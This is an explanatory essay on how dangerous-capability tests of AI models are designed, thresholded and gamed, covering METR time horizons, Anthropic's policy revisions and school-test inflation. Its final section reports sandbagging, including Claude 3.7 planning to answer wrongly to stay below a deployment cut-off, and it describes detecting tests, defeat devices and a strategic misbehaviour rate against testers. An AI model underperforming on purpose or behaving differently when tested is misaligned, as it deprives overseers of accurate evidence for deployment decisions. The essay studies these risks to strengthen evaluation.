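Most dangerous-capability tests are too small for the mathematical guarantee. The proof requires at least 1,900 holdout items for an estimate within 5 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence, and the largest of the four biology tests with cut-offs that OpenAI gave Astra had 322 questions. A small test might still benefit, because Dwork and colleagues got good results with looser settings than the proof requires. The older solution is to collect a new holdout set for each check. An AI developer would write new questions for the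 decision and let researchers reuse the old ones, as long as nobody treats scores on the old questions as a measure of how the model would do on unfamiliar ones.

### When to look for the highest score

Picking the best of many results is right in a rule-out. Testers should try many prompts and tools and go by the highest score, because attackers also keep whatever works. The average over all the prompts would understate the danger. But for a question about typical behaviour, such as how often ordinary users receive false medical advice, the highest score from 20 carefully written prompts gives the wrong answer, because most users will never write prompts like these.

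Even in a rule-out, part of the best prompt's score is luck. Suppose the model's true success rate is 40% with each of 20 prompts, and testers try each prompt on a different set of 100 questions. The best prompt will score about 49% on average. Testers can remove this inflation by running that prompt again on new questions, or they can keep it as a safety margin, since the extra nine points might cause a false alarm but not a miss.

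METR first tries out tools and settings on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set. The choice of tools and settings can noticeably change the results. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with METR's old testing software and 78 minutes on the same tasks with the new software. METR thinks the old setup got slightly better performance from o3. It would make sense to use each model's higher figure to rule out a dangerous ability, but METR needs one consistent method to measure a trend, even if that method suits some models better than others.

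### Running out of difficult tasks

METR's time horizon estimates show how the choice of tasks affects what a test can support. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. METR believes the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Both suites show fast, exponential progress, but GPT-5 would fall below a three-hour cut-off on the old suite and above it on the new one.

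Human completion times are a further source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The growth rate is more stable because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon changes by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate is less certain if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

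Equal jumps in time horizon don't always reflect equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the results for 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small error in measuring a model's ability becomes a large error in its time horizon, so that range would be a bad place for a cut-off.

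Saturation makes estimates more uncertain for the most capable models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous. METR needs a model to fail some long tasks in order to estimate where its success rate drops. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. With so few failures left, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the number literally but still concluded that her forecast for the year had been much too low. The result reasonably supported that conclusion, but it would not have helped a regulator who needed to know whether the model's time horizon was above or below 24 hours.

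In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to make, partly because someone has to find out how long they take people to complete. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Showing that a model fails at most 1% of the time would take 300 separate tasks without a failure, and timing one person on each of 300 sixteen-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of expert work. The need for so many tasks is also why METR doesn't report the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time. If one task in 100 were broken and nobody could solve it, that task alone would account for all the failures a 99% success rate allows.

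Some researchers fill gaps in their data with assumptions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how well the model does without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the usual curve no longer fitted well. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with task lengths from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This is acceptable for a rough estimate, which is how they presented the result. It would be circular in a rule-out, because the developer would be assuming that the model can't do long tasks when they need to show it.

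METR took a more expensive approach and built new tasks for its update of 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Developers can train models intensively on work that a program can check, so a suite made up of such work will tend to overstate research ability as a whole.

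In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results help show where models fall short, but they are hard to use to rule out a capability. If METR's staff had looked at 20 independent designs and found none useful, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate would still be about 14%. A company could have a model produce hundreds of designs and keep the good ones, so even a success rate that low might speed up its research.

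## Committing to a threshold before the results are in

An upper bound of 14% is reassuring if the limit is 20% and worrying if it is 10%, so it matters whether the developer chose the limit before or after seeing the result. Precommitment means fixing the test, the limit and the resulting action before anyone knows the result.

People tend to check an unwelcome result more carefully than a welcome one. Suppose a team expects its model to be safe. If the score is above the cut-off, they look for broken questions and run the test again, but if it is below, they accept it. A dangerous model with a 20% chance of scoring below the cut-off on any one run has a 49% chance of doing so at least once in three independent runs (1 − 0.8^3). This can happen without dishonesty, because each rerun can have a plausible reason. If the team had committed beforehand to using the highest of three scores, the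 model would score below the cut-off only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3).

The pressure to relax a threshold grows as a launch approaches, because a delay is certain to lose the company money, while the harm from a dangerous model is uncertain and would fall mostly on people outside the company. If the company committed to the threshold months earlier, when no product was waiting, testers can point to that commitment.

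### What to fix in advance

| What to fix | What can go wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Question | After a high score, testers decide that helping novices was never the real concern |
| Test version | A new version moves a model across the cut-off, as METR's new tasks could have done with GPT-5 |
| Elicitation effort | Testers stop looking for better prompts once they have a convenient score |
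| Cut-off | The company sets the limit just above the score |
| Decider | Each team assumes that another one will stop the release |
| Action | Everyone agrees that the model crossed the line, but not on what follows |
| Deadline | The company promises safeguards and releases the model before they are ready |

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and found several lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late and had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. The company judged the risk minimal and said it had spent the three extra days on better elicitation. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The delay was minor, but Anthropic could report it as a lapse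 only because it had committed to a date.

### Cut-off, procedure or burden of proof

The strongest commitment is to a cut-off score, because anyone who knows the result can work out what has to happen. OpenAI's 80% mark on its test of tacit laboratory knowledge is close to such a commitment. But a cut-off depends on one test, which may saturate or turn out to measure the wrong thing.

A commitment to a procedure fixes who runs the tests, how often, who decides and what the company publishes, but leaves the verdict open. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for example, requires an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its own main procedures. A reviewer can check this without judging how dangerous the models are, but a company can follow every step and still reach the conclusion it wanted.

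A burden of proof settles what happens when the evidence is unclear. If a developer has to show that a model is safe, an ambiguous result means adding safeguards. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because it could no longer rule out the Critical level. But someone has to judge how strong the argument for safety must be. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, a company that commits only to a burden of proof also judges whether it has met it.

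### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has much more experience with precommitment. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry that opened in 2000, lets researchers publicly record the main outcome a trial will measure before they have results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared trials from before and after 2000. They looked for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had supported between 1970 and 2012. Eligible trials involved adults, had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year, and measured cardiovascular risk, disease or death as their main outcome.

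Of the 55 trials that qualified, 30 were published before 2000, and 17 of those (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). If the true success rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

Registration is a plausible explanation for the fall. A heart trial measures many outcomes, including deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure, and researchers who can choose the main one afterwards can often find one that improved. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients was also improving, which left less for a new drug to add, and earlier trials may have already tested the most promising treatments. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo, rather than another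 treatment, had not changed, and industry co-sponsorship was unrelated to the results. However, they couldn't separate the effect of registration from that of the date, because the registry didn't exist before 2000. Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years would be more informative, and assigning registration at random would be better still.

The lesson also needs adjusting for AI, because medical researchers usually hope to find an effect, whereas a developer with a model to release hopes not to find a dangerous ability. It is easy to find nothing by using a few weak prompts, so fixing the cut-off in advance would give little protection unless the developer also fixed how hard it would try to elicit the ability.

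### A template for experiments on AI agents

Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers who study the behaviour of AI agents should preregister their hypotheses, methods and analysis plans, and that they need to do so even more than those who study people. Recruiting participants is slow and expensive, which limits how many versions of a study anyone tries. Ordinary AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. In an experiment on an AI agent, the researcher can change the prompt, the model, the randomness of its answers or the rule for retrying after a failure, and each new version takes seconds and costs pennies.

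To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in model family, prompt, questions, anchor distance and treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and others the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as evidence that the finding was robust.

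In Vaccaro's template, researchers record the exact version of the model, its settings, its limits on output, time and retries, and the full text of every prompt. If the model runs on a company's servers, they should also record the date, because the company may change the model without renaming it. They name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, and label any other analysis as exploratory.

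The template also requires a rule for handling refusals. How refusals were handled determined whether Astra passed OpenAI's cut-off on the test of tacit laboratory knowledge. If another model grades the answers, the researcher also has to commit to that model's version and instructions in advance.

Researchers must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is often normal when designing a study, but readers should know about it, because the researcher may have chosen the prompt that gave the expected answer. Without disclosure, someone could run the whole experiment in private and then register the version that worked.

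Vaccaro's evidence that preregistration works comes from research on people, where preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. As with the heart trials, the researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful anyway, which weakens the evidence. The argument from cost and flexibility is more persuasive because it applies directly to AI.

A developer would have to adapt the template before using it for a safety decision. Nobody has to act on research results, so the developer would need to state who will decide, what action they would take and by what deadline. Fixing the exact prompts works for a study of typical behaviour, but not for an evaluation meant to rule out a danger, because attackers won't keep to those prompts. For that kind of evaluation, the developer should instead fix the amount of effort, for example 200 hours of expert time, and commit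 to using the highest score.

### Anthropic's commitments from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. The company specified tests in advance, along with details such as how much computing power to spend on elicitation.

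In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The same revision weakened a threshold for models that can survive and copy themselves without human help. Reaching it had triggered stronger safeguards, but Anthropic concluded that abilities at this level didn't call for them. Reaching it would now lead only to more testing and faster preparation.

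In May 2025, the policy still had firm rules for deployment. Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough from the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped much of this in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. It explained that preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", citing biology as its main example, and that governments had been slow to act. Some of the protections it had planned for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to achieve.

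The new policy relies on risk reports and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which the company grades itself. Anthropic states that these goals are "not hard commitments". Missing one can embarrass the company, but it doesn't stop a release. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. By 2 April, Anthropic had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

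In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say their main concern is the loss of an implied promise to pause. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. That promise always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The next version broadened this to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

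The current policy still places a burden of proof on developers, but mostly as advice to the whole industry. A developer whose model crosses a threshold should make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay its own work until it can meet that standard or loses its lead.

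### The two reworded thresholds

Between February and July 2026, Anthropic also rewrote two of the thresholds themselves.

| Threshold | Wording in February 2026 | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | July: models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, or a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating research |
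| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model that could "significantly help threat actors" obtain and use weapons with potential damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | May: a model that could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier", for weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |

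The February wording on AI research was ambiguous, because doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double their progress. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities. This threshold is demanding because progress multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency in using it, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

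In the July revision, Anthropic considered a different case, in which AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it, leaving overall progress unchanged. It decided that this wouldn't count as a dramatic acceleration, because the trend might simply continue. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the point at which AI begins to speed up its own improvement, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

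The February wording on weapons covers any significant help. The May wording covers only a model that lets a well-funded team do the whole job, from design to release, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that only halved an expert team's working time could cross the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic said the change clarified what it had always meant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Claude Opus 4.8*, where he calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and argues that a shortage of top specialists is only one of several barriers.

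"Strictly" is too strong, because the required damage fell from far beyond that of COVID-19 to about the same level. A model that could replace a specialist, but only for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold but not the old one. Mowshowitz is still probably right about the overall effect. Anthropic had already conceded that many models literally met the old wording, so narrowing the kind of help that counts makes a large practical difference.

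Anthropic first applied the new wording to Claude Opus 4.8. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that a model's failure to reach the new threshold doesn't show that it is below the old one. Anthropic had claimed only the converse, that its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. The gap may not have mattered much here, because Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 mainly by comparing it with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had already placed below the old threshold. But the comparison isn't perfect, since Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos on one measure of evading DNA screening and one of predicting how RNA sequences function.

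### Whether a company should revise its thresholds

A commitment matters most when it is hard to keep. Critics argue that a threshold binds nobody if a company can rewrite it as its models approach it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a release will rationalise. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. That would prevent some harm, but it would depend on the company's judgement at the time rather than its commitment.

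Defenders of the rewrite reply that a badly specified threshold can distort what a company reports. If crossing a threshold brings very costly safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to admit crossing it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic partly justified version 3.0 this way. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained the company's reasoning in detail and acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. He also stressed how much work the existing safeguards had taken and argued that the highest security standards aren't currently achievable.

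Williams and Freund began with a negative view and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind less careful competitors, invoke the exception and play down the added risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They still worry that Anthropic largely grades itself, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent.

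Much of the disagreement is about whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause. Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely, so they saw little loss. Someone who thought there was an even chance of a pause would see a much larger loss. The threat of a pause can also be useful even if no pause happens, because it gives staff a reason to finish the safeguards in time. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against biological misuse.

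Neither side wants thresholds that can never change. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would write strict ones. But he wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a company changes a rule in response to something about to happen.

### Checking the dates

One way to tell a correction from a retreat is to ask whether the company made and explained the change before it knew the relevant result. Anthropic publishes its old policies and a dated list of changes, so outsiders can at least try to apply this test.

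Anthropic narrowed a security standard on 14 May 2025 so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It activated the standard for the first time that month. The company explained that a biological attack was more likely to involve outsiders getting past a model's safeguards than an employee stealing the model. But by then it must have had a good idea of which protections it could deliver, so the timing counts against the change.

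The older threshold for AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic conceded that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped it and kept a version of the more demanding threshold above it. The change didn't reverse any verdict, but Anthropic made it knowing what the next verdict was likely to be.

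Anthropic handled the weapons threshold better, because it announced in April that it expected to revise the threshold, when it published its assessment of Mythos under the old wording. The July change to the AI research threshold is harder to judge. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's next risk report covered its models as of 15 July. Anthropic explained the change, but the dates don't show how much it already knew about those models.

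Developers test their models continually and can often predict the next result from the last, so few changes will clearly pass this test. For the first models it assesses after a change, a company can partly compensate by publishing its verdict under both the old and the new wording. Mowshowitz hoped that Anthropic would state explicitly if Opus 4.8 had crossed the old weapons threshold but not the new one. Giving both verdicts takes little extra work, because the evidence is mostly the same.

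A notice period would also help. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy as late as the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give any notice. Mowshowitz learned of the May change only from the system card for Opus 4.8, a model that came out six weeks after the previous one. If looser thresholds took effect only after three months, while stricter ones applied at once, a company would find it much harder to loosen a rule for a model it was about to release.

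## How consequences invite gaming by developers and by models

Fixing a cut-off in advance stops a company from moving it later, but it also gives everyone a target. If a score of 80% delays a release, the developer has a reason to keep the score at 79%, and a model that can work out the rule may aim for 79% too.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI rankings, opens with Goodhart's original sentence. The psychologist Donald Campbell described a similar effect in the same decade. According to Campbell's law, the more a social indicator is used in decisions,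 the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

A test score is useful because it usually correlates with something harder to measure, as reading scores do with the ability to read. Once the score has consequences, people look for the easiest way to change it, which may not change the ability. With AI models this can happen in at least five ways, and each needs a different check.

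| Mechanism | What happens | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the best of many attempts | The developer reports the luckiest of several versions | Testing the chosen version again |
| Training towards the test | The model improves more at the test than at the work it stands for | A different test of the same ability |
| Leaked test items | The model has met the questions or answers in its training data | New questions of the same kind |
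| Weak elicitation | Testers who want a low score stop trying early | A more determined outside tester |
| Strategic behaviour by the model | The model acts differently when its input looks like a test | A comparison with ordinary use |

### Pupils who took two tests

American schools are a good place to measure the effect, because pupils often take two tests of the same subject and only one has consequences. In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded or sanctioned schools based on their scores on a state test called KIRIS. Samples of pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which had no such consequences for their schools. If pupils were learning more, both sets of scores should have risen by similar amounts.

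*The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, a 1998 RAND study by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of Kentucky's large score gains reflected learning and how much was inflation. Koretz told Education Week in 2008 that grade 4 reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on the national one. He called the state gains "bogus". *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004) gives figures for mathematics in Kentucky and Maine.

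| Mathematics, 1992 to 1996 | Gain on the state test | Gain on the national test |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Kentucky, grade 8 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Maine, grade 4 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Maine, grade 8 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

The Maine gains are in standard deviations. The Kentucky gains are on a similar scale, based on the share of pupils who scored proficient on each test. In grade 8, that share rose from 13% to 28% on Kentucky's own test, but only from 14% to 16% on the national one.

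Maine's test had lower stakes than Kentucky's, yet its gap in grade 4 was even larger, so stakes can't be the whole explanation. Both states also dropped multiple-choice questions during these years, which made scores harder to compare over time. But *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that Kentucky's teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to any improvement in knowledge.

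Texas had a similar gap. Pupils there had to pass the state test to graduate, and the results affected some teachers' pay. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that grade 4 reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test between 1994 and 1998, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national test.

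These states are unusually striking examples. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a comparison of 26 states in which state scores rose an average of 0.08 standard deviations more than national ones between 2003 and 2005. They add that some of the difference may be real progress in skills that only the state tests measure. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that inflation is caused not by high stakes but by lax security, which lets school staff cheat. But staff have more reason to cheat when their school's results have consequences, so this is partly a disagreement about the remedy. Better security would stop cheating, but teachers could still drop whatever the test leaves out.

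Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, conclude that evidence of a test's validity gathered under low-stakes conditions is inadequate once schools are held accountable for the scores. People prepare differently when scores have consequences, even if the questions are identical.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI developers usually want high scores on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

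Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site leading up to the release of Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. To see how much a company could gain by luck this way, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

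LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores weren't meaningfully different. It also criticised the paper's simulations because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The simulations are indeed weak evidence, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20, although testing more versions should bring a larger gain under the same assumptions. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

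The overlapping margins support the critics' argument, because identical models can get different scores by luck alone. With margins of about 20 points either way, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about 20 points too high. LMArena is right that new votes remove this luck. It promised that if more than 10 models had been in private testing at once, it would label scores "provisional" until a model had 2,000 new votes after release.

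A model that suits the Arena's voters in particular keeps that advantage when new votes come in. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts resembling those on the site. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect on the real leaderboard, but it shows that a model can improve at this kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

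LMArena also pointed out that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this defence, because a company could still enter dozens of models and release the one that scored best. In at least one case, the scored model also differed from the released one. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how, in April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which briefly ranked second, and released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and revised the policy.

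### Aiming for a low score

In a test of dangerous abilities, developers have the opposite incentive, to score low, and they can do so by stopping elicitation early. This is hard to detect because a test report can list the methods testers tried but seldom the better ones they missed.

A more deliberate method is sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. Ferrara cites work by van der Weij and colleagues, who got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while remaining competent at other things. They did this to show that it was possible, and a developer could do the same.

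A model may also underperform without anyone asking it to. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, reproduce the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in a biology test. The model had access to documentation stating that a high score would prevent its deployment. It worked out the correct answers, then planned to get some wrong to stay below a 50% threshold. Then it reasoned that the exercise was probably a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers. The score was accurate only because of what the model inferred about the test's purpose. The stated cut-off gave the model a reason to consider answering wrongly, and an exploratory test with the same questions would have had no such cut-off.

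In Apollo Research experiments that Ferrara summarises, models did badly on an arithmetic test when a good result would have led to the removal of their arithmetic ability.

### A game between a tester and a model

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to study what testing can achieve against a model that behaves strategically. A tester runs one copy of a model and deploys a second only if the first behaves well. The model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developer doesn't want. If so, it gains by misbehaving after deployment but gains nothing if the tester doesn't deploy it. Neither copy can tell whether it is being tested or has been deployed, so both misbehave with the same probability, p.

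With one test and one use, the first copy passes with probability 1 − p and the second misbehaves with probability p. The model's expected gain is p(1 − p), which is largest when p = 1/2. The tester then catches the model half the time, and misbehaviour gets through a quarter of the time. With n tests, the expected gain from each use is p(1 − p)^n. Setting the derivative to zero gives the model's best strategy:

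p = 1/(n + 1)

| Tests | Best rate of misbehaviour | Chance of passing every test | Misbehaviour in 10,000 uses, if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5,000 |
| 9 | 10% | 39% | 1,000 |
| 99 | 1% | 37% | 100 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |

A misaligned model keeps about a 37% chance of passing all the tests, however many there are, but only by misbehaving less often as tests are added, so adding tests still helps.

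Clean test results are much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can strategically choose how often to misbehave. Suppose a tester initially sees a 50% chance that a model is misaligned. If a misaligned model misbehaved in a fixed 1% of cases, 1,000 clean tests would lower the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it instead chose its rate strategically, the same tests would lower the probability only to about 27%.

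Suppose instead that a misaligned model can detect the test, so it behaves well in every test and misbehaves in all 10,000 uses. The tester learns nothing from the results, and the probability of misalignment stays at 50%. The rule of three can no longer bound failures in ordinary use, however many clean runs there are.

A model also weakens an evaluation if it recognises only some of the tests. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten but never mistakes ordinary use for a test. A thousand tests then provide only about as much evidence as 100 tests it doesn't recognise, and a model that passes will misbehave in about 100 uses out of 10,000 instead of 10.

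Now suppose that no test contains a clue that it is a test, but 1% of ordinary uses contain something that could never appear in a test. The model does best by misbehaving only in those 100 uses. It then passes every test, and adding more tests of the same kind makes no difference. With 1,000 tests, this strategy becomes the best one once more than about 1 use in 1,000 contains such a clue.

The game is deliberately simple. It assumes that the tester notices every instance of misbehaviour, but a real model might write a security flaw that looks like an honest mistake. It also assumes that a misaligned model calculates its best strategy, which current models may do poorly or not at all. But a system can behave as if it were strategic without calculating anything. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated organisms in which researchers tried to remove those that copied themselves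 quickly by checking their copying rate at particular moments. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly except at those moments.

### How well models recognise tests

Ferrara borrows the term "defeat device" from car emissions regulation. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected when a car was in a laboratory test and cut emissions during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

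Ferrara defines an AI system as having a defeat device if some feature of its input distinguishes tests from ordinary use, its behaviour changes with that feature without anyone declaring it, and the change makes its test result look better than its result in use. A model that openly refuses a suspicious request doesn't qualify, nor does one that handles unfamiliar questions badly. Sandbagging lowers the model's score but still counts, because it makes the model look safe to deploy.

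Ferrara classifies 30 documented cases and judges that 19 emerged from training without anyone building them in. The cases aren't a representative sample, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. The definition is also very broad, covering both models that have memorised benchmark answers and models that reason about whether they are being tested. New questions would expose the first kind but might not expose the second.

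Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, provides the detection part of a defeat device. Ferrara cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given a random test and a random ordinary interaction, a model with this score would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Newer models can probably do better, since this ability tends to improve along with others.

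A model that recognises a test won't necessarily exploit it, but its behaviour can shift a lot when something in the prompt encourages it. In a 2026 experiment by Chaudhary, which Ferrara also cites, specially optimised prompts induced test-aware behaviour that lowered some leading models' benchmark scores by up to 94 percentage points. Chaudhary searched for prompts with this effect, so the figure shows what is possible but is little evidence of how models behave in ordinary tests.

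Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a limit on how much a model's average harm can differ between tests and use:

difference ≤ B × √(2I)

B is the greatest harm possible in one interaction, and I is the amount of information the interaction carries about whether it is a test. If I is zero, the model can't behave differently in tests and in use. Suppose tests and uses are equally common and a single clue tells them apart 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Then I is about 0.02 in natural units, and the model's failure rate could differ between tests and use by up to 20 percentage points. A model that uses a weak clue could therefore meet a cut-off of a few per cent in tests and exceed it in use.

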